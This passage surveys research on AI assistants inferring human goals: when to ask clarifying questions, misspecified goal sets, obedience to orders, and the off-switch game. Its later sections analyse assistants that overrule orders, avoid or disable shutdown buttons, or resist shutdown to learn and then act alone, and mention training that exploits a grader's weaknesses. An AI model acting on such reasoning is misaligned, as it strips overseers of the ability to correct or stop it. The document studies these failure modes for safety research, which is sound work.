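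REVOIR then estimates what it would gain by acting now and by asking first. Suppose that giving the answer a ends the conversation. Let G(a, θ) be how well a serves a user with intent θ, which a language model estimates, and let C be the cost of a message to the user. The value of acting is

V_act(b) = max over a of [ Σ wⁿ G(a, θⁿ) − C(a) ].

To value a question q, the program simulates a user with each intent θⁿ and writes the reply mₙ that this user would give. It updates the belief to b′ₙ and works out how well it could then act:

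V_ask(b) = max over q of [ Σ wⁿ ( V_act(b′ₙ) − C(mₙ) ) − C(q) ].

The assistant asks a question only if V_ask, the value of asking, is greater than V_act, the value of acting. It takes the maximum over only the few candidate messages that a language model has written, for example five questions and one answer.

Suppose a user asks, "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th Street?" Edmund Gwenn played the part in the 1947 film and Richard Attenborough in the 1994 remake. The assistant assigns a probability of 0.7 to the user meaning the original and 0.3 to the remake. The right name scores 1, the wrong name scores 0, and asking a question and getting a reply subtracts 0.1. Answering "Edmund Gwenn" immediately has an expected score of 0.7. Asking which film the user means always leads to the right name, so its expected score is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, and the assistant should ask.

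The decision changes if the user can correct a wrong answer. Acting then also brings information, and REVOIR estimates its value as

V_act(b) ≈ R(b) + (1 − max wⁿ) · Σ wⁿ ( R(b″ₙ) − C(kₙ) ),

where R(b) is the value of the answer without any correction, kₙ is the correction that a user with intent θⁿ would give, and b″ₙ is the belief after it. The factor 1 − max wⁿ is a rough estimate of the chance that the user will need to correct the answer. If a correction also costs 0.1, answering "Edmund Gwenn" is now worth 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97.

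| | Answer "Edmund Gwenn" now | Ask which film first |
|---|---|---|
| The answer ends the conversation | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| The user can correct the answer | 0.97 | 0.90 |

A question always takes up the user's time, but a guess does so only when it is wrong and the user has to correct it. Asking would be better again if wrong answers did damage, or if a correction took the user more than about three times as long as a question.

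The rough estimate can overvalue an answer that covers several readings, which can lead the program to choose badly. Suppose naming both actors is worth 0.85 to either user. Few users would correct such an answer, but the formula still uses a 30% chance of a correction. It values the answer at 0.85 + 0.27 = 1.12, although a conversation can earn at most 1.

### Why information gain can pick a useless question

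Many other assistants choose the question that should reduce their uncertainty most, measured by the expected information gain, H(b) − E[H(b′)]. Here H is entropy, and b and b′ are the assistant's beliefs before and after the answer. This measure doesn't account for whether the answer would change what the assistant does.

Suppose the assistant is also unsure whether the user needs the actor's name for a quiz or an essay, and considers both equally likely. The purpose is unrelated to the film and doesn't change the name.

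| Question | Information gain | Improvement in the expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Do you mean the original or the remake? | 0.88 bits | 0.3 |
| Is this for a quiz or an essay? | 1 bit | 0 |

An assistant that maximises information gain would ask about the quiz. It would also keep asking after it knew which film the user meant, because some uncertainty would remain.

Information gain is a special case of REVOIR's calculation. If the reward for acting is log b(θ), the logarithm of the assistant's own belief in the true intent, then the expected reward is −H(b), where H is entropy. If messages carry no penalty and the user makes no corrections, the difference in expected reward between asking and acting is exactly the information gain. An assistant that uses information gain therefore behaves as if its task were to become certain of the user's intent.

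### Results on ambiguous questions

The first test used CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions, each with several possible intents and a reference answer for each intent. One language model played the user and also graded the final answers from 0 to 1. The assistants could ask up to ten questions. Messages carried no penalty up to a set length (100 words for the assistant and 50 for the user in the main tests), so REVOIR could stop as soon as no question was expected to improve the result.

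The table gives results for assistants built on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. In the last two columns, the user could correct the answer up to five times. In ReAct, a common method, the model reasons in words before each step and decides for itself whether to ask.

| Assistant | Questions, no corrections allowed | Grade | Questions and corrections | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | 0 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 |
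| REVOIR | 1.9 | 0.54 | 2.2 | 0.56 |
| Same method with information gain | 2.0 | 0.53 | 3.6 | 0.56 |
| Asks until its belief is concentrated enough | 3.9 | 0.52 | 11.9 | 0.54 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.54 | 5.1 | 0.57 |
| Knows the reference answer | 0 | 0.62 | 0 | 0.62 |

REVOIR's main advantage was that it interrupted the user less. With higher word limits and the first answer final, the information-gain version asked up to nine questions without scoring above 0.54, while REVOIR reached 0.55 with four to six. The grades differed little, and even an assistant that knew the reference answer and reworded it scored only 0.62. The grading was also imprecise. When people preferred one of two answers, the grades agreed with them in 41 of 57 cases.

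When users could make corrections, REVOIR asked fewer questions at every word limit, as the film example suggests. Its total number of questions and corrections rose slightly at the lowest limit, shown in the table, but fell at all higher limits. The total rose for every other method that asked questions. With GPT-5.4-mini, a newer model, information gain and the concentration rule led to 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR for similar grades, depending on the settings.

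More reasoning did not lead ReAct assistants to ask more. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the "low" level, it asked for very little clarification, and its grades improved only slightly and unevenly. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed similar trends. The researchers suggest that the models spent the extra reasoning on composing a better answer instead of considering whether they had understood the question. All three are small models, so the strongest models may behave differently.

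Asking less can also work well. When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite answered at once with some reasoning, it scored higher than any of the assistants that asked questions. It often gave long answers that covered several readings of the question, such as listing the actors from four versions of Miracle on 34th Street. This worked well in the test because the grading did not penalise length, but a user who wanted one name would have had to search the answer for it. Covering every reading is also impossible when the assistant has to act, for instance by cooking a meal.

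*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) suggests another reason not to leave the decision entirely to the model. In its experiments, language models placed pieces according to instructions that were sometimes ambiguous. Given pictures of the pieces, all three models asked more often when their stated beliefs were more spread out. But the spread was a weak predictor of wrong placements, so a simple rule such as "ask when unsure" would often fail.

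### Results on household preferences

In ADAPT, a benchmark by Patel and colleagues, an assistant prepares meals in a text simulation with more than 230 objects. The user has hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks before food. The score is the percentage of these preferences that the final result satisfies. All the assistants in the table used Llama-3.1-70B. "Familiar" users are simulated people whose preferences were available for training or as examples.

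| Assistant | Familiar users | New users | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |
| ReAct | 36.1% | 36.8% | 2.3–2.4 |
| Fine-tuned to ask useful questions | 44.1% | 42.9% | 9.5–9.8 |
| Always asks | 52.1% | 50.8% | about 22 |
| REVOIR, no examples | 51.5% | 49.5% | 2.0–2.2 |
| REVOIR, with examples | 58.8% | 56.0% | 2.0–2.1 |
| Knows the preferences | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |

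When its prompt included examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 13 to 15 percentage points more of the user's preferences than the fine-tuned assistant did and asked about a fifth as many questions. The figures for the other assistants come from Patel and colleagues' paper rather than from new runs alongside REVOIR.

The quality of REVOIR's belief mattered at least as much to this gain as its rule for asking. In the table, REVOIR uses a factored belief, with a separate probability for each preference. In another version, each particle was a complete set of preferences, and six particles had to represent all the combinations, even though ten yes-or-no preferences already allow 1,024. Without examples, this version satisfied only 33% to 36%, no better than ReAct, although it compared asking with acting in the same way. Examples raised this to about 50%.

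REVOIR beat an assistant that always asked, which put 22 questions to the user. Even an assistant that knew every preference satisfied only 65.5% of them, so much of the difficulty lay in making a plan that followed them. The assistant that always asked probably failed to use many of the answers it received. REVOIR also had information from the examples about common preferences before it asked anything.

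### What one question ahead can miss

REVOIR calculates the value of a question as if the assistant will act immediately after the reply, so it can miss questions that are useful only in combination. Suppose a request has four equally likely readings, each needing a different answer. The right answer earns 1 point, and each yes-or-no question deducts 0.3 points but rules out half of the remaining readings. One question raises the expected points from answering by only 0.25, so REVOIR doesn't ask it. Two questions would raise them by 0.75, which is more than the 0.6 points deducted.

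| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Answer now | 0.25 |
| Ask one question, then answer | 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.20 |
| Ask two questions, then answer | 1 − 0.6 = 0.40 |

REVOIR compares only the first two plans, so it would answer now, although asking twice is better. In Cops and Robbers, a similarly short look-ahead instead led a planner to ask too much.

REVOIR also cannot mix questions with physical work. On ADAPT, it had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, while the other assistants could ask at any point. A cook might reasonably start on the eggs and ask about the milk later, once it was clear the recipe needed some. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues list both limits as problems for future work.

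### Goals that change during the conversation

In REVOIR's game, the user's intent is fixed and the assistant gradually discovers it. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) argues that people often work out what they want as they talk. A shopper may start with "buy cake ingredients", settle on a vanilla cake for 12, and only mention that it should be dairy-free after the assistant asks.

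Their open-universe assistance game replaces the single goal θ with a set of goals that can grow, shrink or change at each step. The reward is the number of current goals that the assistant has satisfied. After each exchange, their program, GOOD, uses a language model to propose new sets of goals and remove unlikely ones. In one version, the model compares the sets two at a time and decides which better fits the conversation. A win adds two points to a set's wins and two to its rival's losses. If both seem equally likely, each gets a win, and if both seem equally unlikely, each gets a loss. The program then scores each set as

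wins / (wins + losses).

A set with six points for wins and two for losses therefore scores 0.75. This score measures how well the set does against the alternatives, not the probability that it is right, and the scores of all the sets need not add up to 1. GOOD passes the sets with high, stable scores to a language model, which chooses the next action. GOOD also flags the uncertain sets so the model can decide to talk about them, but it never calculates the value of asking a question.

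On 30 multiple-choice questions, comparing goals in pairs always ranked the right one first, while asking a model directly succeeded 56% to 63% of the time. The right goal was always among the candidates in this test, and the next section covers cases where it is not. On shopping, household and coding tasks with simulated users, at least one version of GOOD did as well as or better than assistants that worked from the conversation or a summary of it. Ma and colleagues also report much higher scores for how easily a reader could trace actions back to goals, but their grading penalised any assistant that did not display its goals.

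### Training a model to infer the goal

Proposing and scoring hypotheses takes many calls to a language model, which is slow when a person is moving around and needs help immediately. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, trained small models to produce several weighted hypotheses at once. Nobody had to label the training data with the true goals. The model earns a reward for hypotheses that explain what the person did:

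R = Σ qᵢ [ log P(actions | θᵢ) + log P(θᵢ) ] − Σ qᵢ log qᵢ,

where qᵢ is the probability that the model gives to hypothesis θᵢ. A planner or another language model estimates how likely the actions would be under each hypothesis.

For a given list of different hypotheses, the reward is highest when the probabilities follow Bayes' rule. In the soup-or-sandwich kitchen, the prior times the likelihood after one tomato is 0.42 for soup and 0.08 for a sandwich. Reporting 84% and 16%, as Bayes' rule requires, gives a reward of −0.69. Being certain of soup gives −0.87, and keeping the original 60% and 40% gives −0.86. The last term in the formula discourages the model from becoming certain too early.

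In a household simulator, a helper using Qwen3-4B, a small open model, sped up the task by 19.1% after training, compared with 2.3% before. The gain fell to 10.3% with a single hypothesis and to 5.2% without the last term in the formula, so having several well-spread hypotheses made a large difference. In a simpler grid game, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash gave no speed-up because their guesses kept changing and the helper kept turning round.

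Twelve people then did four household tasks in the simulator. The trained model made them 19.7% faster and Gemini 3 Flash made them 23.4% faster, but the difference was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues' helper watches people but never asks them questions. Their method could reduce the computation needed for REVOIR's belief, but another part of the program would still have to decide when to ask.

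### Learning what to ask without planning

An assistant can also learn to ask good questions through practice, without simulating the replies each time. *IntentRL* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this to deep-research agents, which may browse the web for half an hour before writing a report. Asking a few questions first takes much less time than a misunderstanding would waste.

The team started with 50 research tasks. They removed details from each request and kept them as hidden intents. They then added further intents from the rubric for grading the report, such as a preference for a certain kind of analysis. From these, they generated 2,347 turns of example dialogue. They trained a small language model on the examples and had it question a simulated user. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on a mixture of the examples and these new conversations. The reward for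 a question was

2 × (similarity to the closest hidden intent) + (format score),

where the format score is highest for a message with only one question. In the later training, repeated or irrelevant questions earned a penalty instead.

In the tests, the trained model asked nine questions, and another model rewrote the request using the replies. On one benchmark, this raised the average score of OpenAI's deep-research agent from 36.6 to 44.9, compared with 40.3 when the agent used its own built-in questions. Scores for Qwen's agent rose from 39.4 to 43.7. These results may overstate the benefit, because the simulated user's hidden intents came partly from the rubrics used to grade the reports. On a benchmark that used profiles of real people instead, the gains were proportionally smaller but still clear. The personalisation score of Qwen's agent rose from 5.73 to 6.17.

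IntentRL learns what to ask but not whether to ask. It always uses all its turns, even if the request is already clear. Nine turns worked best on average, and the reports were slightly worse with twelve. The reward also depends on whether a question resembles a hidden intent, not on how much the reply improves the report, so IntentRL could favour questions with little practical value.

A learned policy can make an assistant's answers worse if its training rewards the wrong thing. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues adapted ADAPT's fine-tuning method to CondAmbigQA. The resulting assistant asked two or three questions but scored 0.45, below the 0.49 it would have got by answering immediately. They suspect that the training favoured questions that made the reference answer more probable, whether or not those questions helped the model write a good answer. REVOIR avoids this problem by estimating the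 quality of the final answer directly, although its estimates can also be wrong. Nobody appears to have compared REVOIR and IntentRL on the same task.

### Training language models through assistance games

Laidlaw and colleagues propose making the assistance game part of a language model's main training, in place of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Their outline works like this:

1. Collect a large set of written descriptions of tasks that people might want done, and draw one as the hidden goal.
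2. Give the description to a language model that plays the human, perhaps after further training on real conversations.
3. Let the human and the assistant exchange messages until the human ends the conversation.
4. Have another language model read the description, judge whether the assistant completed the task, and reward it accordingly.

Because the reward depends on the whole conversation, the assistant can benefit in the fifth message from a question it asked in the first. Laidlaw and colleagues also expect less deception, because an assistant that fooled the simulated human into thinking the task was finished would still get a low reward from the judge, which has access to the actual task. In programming, the judge could be a set of tests that the human cannot fully see, so the assistant would have a reason to look for bugs the human had missed.

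This argument is strongest for tasks with reliable tests. A language model that grades an essay or a business plan can also make mistakes, and training could teach the assistant to exploit the grader's weaknesses instead of the user's.

Researchers have tried parts of the plan on small models. Suh and colleagues, whose simulated users appeared in the previous section, came close to the whole plan when they rewarded the assistant for entire conversations, using the average score from two language-model judges. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes a similar experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant. Every trained version improved on the original, and rewards from the simulated user worked better than rewards from a separate judge. However, the experiment rewarded the assistant after every turn and used the user's intent as the opening message, so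 the assistant had less to find out.

No major AI laboratory appears to have reported training its main assistant this way by late 2026. The closest example described here is IntentRL, developed partly at Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, but it trains a separate model that only asks questions.

These experiments used ordinary reinforcement learning, the kind of method that taught the first Minecraft assistant to do nothing. Language models probably avoid this failure because they can already give useful answers before this training starts, so their attempts to help are usually rewarded. A language assistant could also learn to predict the hidden task description as the conversation goes on, much as AssistanceZero predicts the blueprint, but neither Suh and colleagues nor Luo and colleagues trained their models to do this.

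## When the true goal is not among those considered

The language assistants in the previous section can plan only for goals that a language model has proposed, and the human's true goal may not be among them. A designer may also forget a goal, or describe goals by features that leave out something people care about. The assistant then has to explain the human's behaviour with goals that are all wrong.

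### How a wrong belief becomes a confident one

Bayes' rule compares the goals on the list with each other, and their probabilities always add up to 1. Suppose the kitchen assistant considers soup, a sandwich and an omelette equally likely, but the human wants a salad. The human takes lettuce, then a cucumber, then a lemon. The human model gives each of these moves a probability of 5% if the goal is a sandwich and 1% if it is soup or an omelette.

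| What the human has taken | Belief in soup | Belief in a sandwich | Belief in an omelette | Probability of these moves under the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 33% | 33% | 33% | – |
| Lettuce | 14% | 71% | 14% | 2.3% |
| Lettuce and cucumber | 4% | 93% | 4% | 0.09% |
| Lettuce, cucumber and lemon | 1% | 98% | 1% | 0.004% |

The assistant becomes almost certain that the goal is a sandwich, although that goal explains the human's moves badly. The number in the last column shows that something is wrong, but Bayes' rule divides by it and then discards it, so the belief would look the same if the human had behaved exactly like someone making a sandwich.

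With the rewards used earlier, serving the sandwich now seems to be worth 9.7 but is really worth −10. Asking questions may not prevent the mistake. After the cucumber, serving already seems to be worth 8.5, compared with 7 for asking, so asking no longer seems worthwhile. If the assistant had asked after the lettuce, the human would have said "salad", a reply the model does not include. A deeper search would not help either, because every simulated human wants one of the three listed dishes.

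If the assistant had given salad a starting probability of 1%, and had assumed that someone making salad would make each of the three moves with a probability of 50%, it would now give salad a probability of 97%. A starting probability of zero stays at zero whatever the human does, which is why Fern and Tadepalli's limit on rejected offers doesn't apply when the true goal is not among those considered.

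### Following orders or acting on inferred preferences

The human in the kitchen could tell the assistant to stop. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied when an assistant should follow such an order and when it should act on what it has inferred about the human's preferences.

In their model, the human orders an action at each step, and the assistant decides whether to carry it out or do something else. The reward is a weighted sum of the action's features,

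R(s, a; θ) = θ · φ(s, a).

For a coffee machine, the features φ might be strength and sweetness, and θ would be the weights the human gives them. The assistant knows the features and learns the weights from the human's orders. The human is Boltzmann-rational, so some orders are mistakes. To keep the analysis simple, each step is a choice that does not affect later ones.

Milli and colleagues measure obedience by the probability that the assistant follows an order, and the benefit of disobedience by the autonomy advantage, the expected extra reward compared with always obeying. An assistant that always obeys has an advantage of zero, so any gain requires some disobedience.

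If the assistant's model is correct, their theorems favour acting on inferred preferences:

- The best assistant chooses the action with the highest reward under its average estimate of θ. On average, it never does worse than an obedient one.
- It obeys every order only if the human never makes mistakes. In that case, the order is the best action for every goal that fits the earlier orders, so the assistant has no reason to choose another.
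- As its estimate approaches the true θ, the assistant gains as much as possible. It then follows orders only when they are the best choice.

People who make more mistakes benefit more in the end, because the assistant has more errors to correct. They also give less reliable evidence, so the assistant takes longer to learn what they want.

The theoretically best assistant combines the orders with its starting belief, which can outweigh the first order. Milli and colleagues also considered a maximum-likelihood assistant, which picks the weights that make the observed orders most probable. This assistant follows the first order if any weights make it the best action, so it tends to be more obedient at the start. Having the wrong value of β for the human doesn't change its actions, but it may change the best assistant's. The next section covers such errors about how people act.

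### Missing features and superfluous ones

These results change if the assistant does not know everything the human cares about. Suppose a coffee machine offers three drinks that score −1, 0 and 1 for both strength and sweetness, and the human orders the middle one. If the weights the human gives to strength and sweetness add up to a positive number, the third drink is best, and if the sum is negative, the first is. No weights make the middle drink the single best, so the machine treats the order as a mistake. The human may have chosen it because it was the only hot drink, but the machine does not take temperature into account.

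Milli and colleagues simulated this kind of error with ten possible actions and randomly drawn features and weights. The human cared about ten features, and the assistant used maximum likelihood with either too few features or too many.

It is safer to include too many features in an assistant's model than too few. Assistants whose models lacked features obeyed less than they should have, because they treated orders that depended on a missing feature as noise and overruled them. They could earn less than an assistant that always obeyed. Assistants with extra features obeyed more than they would have with the correct model, but still gained as much as possible in the long run because they could learn that the extra features had no weight.

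In the proposed test for missing features, the assistant obeys the first few orders and checks whether maximum likelihood, applied to each order alone, would have led it to obey. With the right features, nearly every order should pass this check. If too many fail, the assistant stops trusting its model and keeps obeying. With a trial period of ten orders, this assistant did better than the original when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

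However, adding features to the model makes the assistant safer but makes the test worse at detecting any that are still missing. With one feature, only the actions with the highest and lowest scores can ever be best, so at most two of the ten possible orders pass. With nine or more randomly drawn features, each of the ten actions is best under some choice of weights, so every order passes, even if the human cares about a feature the assistant has never recorded.

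### Why uncertainty can make an assistant accept shutdown

The most important order is the one to stop. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an assistant has a reason to leave its off switch working. In the game, the assistant can act at once, bypassing the human; propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the assistant off; or switch itself off, which is worth 0.

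Let U be the action's value to the human. If the human always makes the right choice, waiting is worth the average of max(U, 0), since the human allows good actions and switches the assistant off before bad ones. This is never less than the value of acting at once or switching off. If the assistant thinks U could be either positive or negative, waiting is worth strictly more, so the off switch is useful to the assistant. In the original kitchen, where the assistant is 60% confident that the human wants soup, serving soup at once is worth 2, but proposing it and waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6.

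Real people sometimes press the switch at the wrong time. Suppose an action is worth 10 with probability b and −10 otherwise, and the human makes the right decision with probability q in either case. If b is at least one half, the difference between waiting and acting is

[10bq − 10(1 − b)(1 − q)] − [10b − 10(1 − b)] = 10(q − b).

The assistant should therefore wait only if the human is more likely to be right than the assistant believes itself to be. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. It is clear what the car should do, and the toddler is a poor judge, so the car should not give the toddler an off switch.

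The same rule is dangerous when the assistant hasn't considered the human's true goal. After the lemon, the assistant is 98% sure that the human wants a sandwich. If it expects the human to make the right decision 95% of the time, it calculates that it should ignore the switch. But it is this confident only because no other goal it considered explains the lettuce better.

For a belief about U in the shape of a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the general incentive to wait,

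Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(correction).

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows the action, and π′ is how fast this probability rises with U. The first term grows with the assistant's uncertainty and with how closely the human's decisions track the action's value. The second term is the loss that would result if the human's corrections were random.

In the simulations, the assistant was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Too much uncertainty made it choose badly, especially when it had many actions to choose from, so a designer cannot simply make it as uncertain as possible. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) studies a later version of the game in which the human can first send information about their preferences. It similarly finds that if the human's rationality is limited, the assistant will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

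### Shutdown when the program contains an error

The off-switch result assumes that the assistant's uncertainty is well founded. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that a shutdown button is needed most when that assumption fails, and gives a series of small games in which it fails.

The human's goal θ is 0 or 1, with equal probability. A safe action is worth 1, and a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. There is a 10% chance that the programmers made a sign error and the assistant calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ. This is 2 or 54, both more than 1, so the faulty assistant takes the risky action whatever it learns about θ. In 5% of games, the assistant is faulty and θ is 1, which contributes −2.5 to the average reward. The reward in the other games is at most 2, so the average is negative whatever orders the human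 gives.

Carey then adds a shutdown order and tries several ways to make the faulty assistant obey it.

| Design | What the faulty assistant does | Best average reward for the human |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant decides whether to obey | Ignores the order | Negative |
| The program forces it to obey | Shuts down | 0.9 |
| As above, but the assistant can avoid situations where the button works | Avoids them | Negative |
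| It also earns a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, but so does an assistant without the error | 0 |
| It earns what it would have earned by continuing, and avoiding the button has a small cost | Shuts down | Positive |
| The same reward, but avoiding the button brings a small gain | Avoids the button | Negative |

The last two rows differ only in whether avoiding the button brings a small loss or a small gain, which a designer can hardly control. Carey concludes that the shutdown mechanism should be a small, separate piece of code that people can verify, and that it should work even if the reward function or the starting belief is wrong. The assistant must also have no reason to remove it, but Carey leaves open how to achieve this.

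The same paper shows how Milli and colleagues' test can fail. Suppose the assistant's software treats a good action and a bad one as the same, and always carries out the bad one. The assistant predicts every order perfectly during the trial period, then takes the bad action forever.

These examples don't contradict the off-switch theorem, which requires a correct belief. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list wrong models as a subject for future work. The faulty assistant in Carey's games gives no probability to the true reward function, and a designer could try to avoid this by including many more possible reward functions. Carey replies that nobody can reason exactly over all possible worlds and values, so real assistants will depend on approximations, any of which might contain an error.

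### Will the assistant still defer once it has learned enough?

Another objection applies even if the program works as intended. An uncertain assistant accepts correction because the human knows something it doesn't. The Arbital article *Problem of fully updated deference* points out that the assistant could instead resist shutdown, learn what the human knows, and then act without them.

The article imagines an AI with three possible goals. It starts to pursue the first, and people move towards the off switch, which tells it that the first goal is wrong. The other two are now equally likely. With some invented numbers, its options might look like this:

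| Option | Value according to the AI's belief |
|---|---|
| Pursue a compromise between the two goals | 5 |
| Shut down and let people pursue the right one | 7 |
| Resist shutdown, find out which goal is right, then pursue it | 10 |

The last option gives the AI a reason to resist being shut down. Without it, the AI would shut down, even though it is better than people at pursuing either goal. The AI has this reason even before it has learned anything, because it can foresee that it will learn. *The Off-Switch Game* had already noted this possibility. In the game, the human's decision is the only source of information, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that an assistant with other sources might disable the switch, learn from those sources and then decide.

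If one of the two remaining goals is correct, resisting is also good for people, who would get 10 instead of 7. The objection is most serious when the true goal is not on the list. The AI would still calculate a value of 10, but the result could be disastrous for people, and the AI would treat their attempts to stop it only as evidence for one of the wrong goals.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) prints an exchange on this point between Stuart Russell, one of the researchers behind the off-switch game, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Russell gave three replies to the objection:

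- Continuing to observe is itself an action that the AI can propose to people. Unless it is certain to be harmless, they might have a good reason to forbid it, so the off-switch argument applies to it as well.
- An AI becomes certain of a terrible goal only if its designers gave every better goal a probability of zero. They should begin with a broad distribution instead.
- A small error may not matter. If people get 99.9% of the benefit they would have had from the correct goal, they are probably still much better off than without help.

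Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops learning when it no longer expects to find useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. It then acts on the average of the goals it still considers possible. He expects this average to be far from human values for any learning rule that people currently know how to write down. The AI would do what people want if the rule were perfect, but it would not let them correct an imperfect one. In this view, uncertainty about goals could help an AI learn human values, but it does not make the AI correctable.

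According to Astral Codex Ten, the disagreement comes down to whether the AI could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct. The salad example shows that this can happen if the AI gives the true goal a probability of zero, and Russell does not dispute this. Milli and colleagues' results with superfluous features give some support to Russell's broad starting distribution, but they come from a simulation with ten weights in which the larger space always included the true goal. The 99.9% argument is weaker because it defines a small error as one with a small effect. Leaving out one feature may also look like a small error, but in the simulations missing features could make the assistant worse than an obedient one.

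### Noticing that no goal fits

An assistant can at least keep the number that Bayes' rule discards. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, do this by treating β in the Boltzmann-rational model as unknown. The robot maintains a joint belief,

b′(θ, β) ∝ P(h | s, θ, β) · b(θ, β).

If one of the goals the robot considers explains the person's actions well, a high value of β fits best. If none does, the actions seem random under every goal, and the robot's belief shifts to low values of β.

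In the kitchen, the assistant could consider the possibility that its model explains nothing and that the human is equally likely to take any of ten ingredients. Suppose it gives this possibility a starting probability of 50%. If the possibility is true, the three ingredients taken, in that order, have a probability of 0.1%, compared with 0.004% under the original model. After the lemon, the probability that the model explains nothing is 96%, and the belief in a sandwich is only 36%, close to where it started.

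Bobu and colleagues tested the idea on a robot arm that carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. The robot's model had three features: efficient movement, the cup's distance from the table and its distance from a laptop. Twelve people guided the arm by hand to demonstrate how it should move.

- When people kept the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the right goal.
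- When they kept it away from their own body, a feature the robot did not have, confidence was low for every goal.
- When the person was in a different place but the arm's start and end points were the same, some of the routes that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop. The robot then confidently inferred the wrong goal from these routes.
- When people kept the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually. The robot's cost function favoured lowering it at once, so single demonstrations gave unclear results. All twelve together pointed to the right goal.

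A person can also correct the robot by pushing it while it moves. The full calculation is too slow for this, so the robot compares the push with the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. Suppose someone twists the cup upright and happens to lower it slightly. A much gentler push straight down would have lowered it just as far, so the robot concludes that the person was probably not trying to change the height.

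Twelve other people used both this version and one with a fixed β. The two performed about equally well when people corrected a feature in the robot's model. When the feature was missing from the model, the fixed-β version wrongly changed the weights on other features, and the new version made significantly smaller errors. People noticed fewer unwanted changes with the new version, but they did not rate it significantly higher for understanding what they wanted. The new version still could not learn that the cup should be upright.

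Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot tell a missing goal from a wrong model of how people act. The method also needs more varied evidence as the set of goals grows, because some goal in a large set will nearly always explain a single demonstration. The same difficulty limits Milli and colleagues' test.

The two groups also suggest different responses when none of the candidate goals fits the person's behavior. Milli and colleagues' assistant obeys the person. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot could stop and ask, or could ignore a correction it can't explain and carry on. Carrying on may be reasonable after an accidental bump, but it would be wrong if the person is trying to stop the robot for a reason its model doesn't include.

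### Helping without inferring a goal

An assistant can avoid the problem of a missing goal by not using a list of goals. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, built assistants that increase the human's empowerment, which measures how much the human's actions can affect what happens next. Formally, empowerment is the largest possible mutual information between a sequence of the human's actions and the state it leads to. In a world without chance, this is the logarithm of the number of states the human can reach in a given number of steps. If moving a box doubles that number from 8 to 16, empowerment rises from 3 bits to 4.

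The first test of the idea used a grid where heavy blocks trapped a simulated human. The assistant could move the blocks but did not know where the human wanted to go. The table gives the success rate over 100 trials, with the average number of steps in successful trials in brackets.

| Assistant | Human trapped in a corner | Human trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers one of two goals, including the true one | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
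| Infers one of two goals, both wrong | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Treats every square as a possible goal | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Increases empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |
| Knows the goal | 100% (4.1) | 100% (1.91) |

When goal inference failed, the assistant had put a block on the square that the human wanted to reach. The human stood next to it and waited, which gave the assistant no further evidence, so neither of them moved again. In the third row, the assistant considered every square a possible goal, including the right one, but was too uncertain to avoid blocking it. A longer list alone therefore can't be relied on to prevent this failure. Empowerment avoided it but led to a longer route, and goal inference was better when the list was short and correct.

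Twenty people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A program that could not see the flags adjusted the players' commands. One version of the program was trained only to land successfully. The other also received a small bonus for empowerment, estimated from how widely the lander's final positions varied in ten random simulations. People landed successfully 33% of the time with the bonus and 17% without it. The bonus made the program steady the craft, which left people free to steer.

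*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) extends the approach to larger tasks. It uses effective empowerment, which measures how much the human's actual choices affect the future, rather than the most that any choices could. A neural network estimates this from experience. In three kitchens from the cooking game Overcooked, the new assistant, paired with a simulated human, scored higher than an assistant that inferred rewards. In the smallest kitchen, it scored 91, compared with 39 for reward inference, 5 for Du and colleagues' method and 69 for an assistant that moved at random. The tests did not include real people.

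The same paper proves that, over a long enough period, high effective empowerment guarantees a certain average reward for a Boltzmann-rational human. The proof assumes that the human's possible rewards are spread evenly over all the states of the world, but real goals are not. In Minecraft, an assistant that kept every possible blueprint within reach would not use most of what it could guess about the player's plans.

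Empowerment has also worked with language models, in the study by Ellis and colleagues described earlier. It may suit this use because the person can make the important decisions and leave the predictable parts to the assistant.

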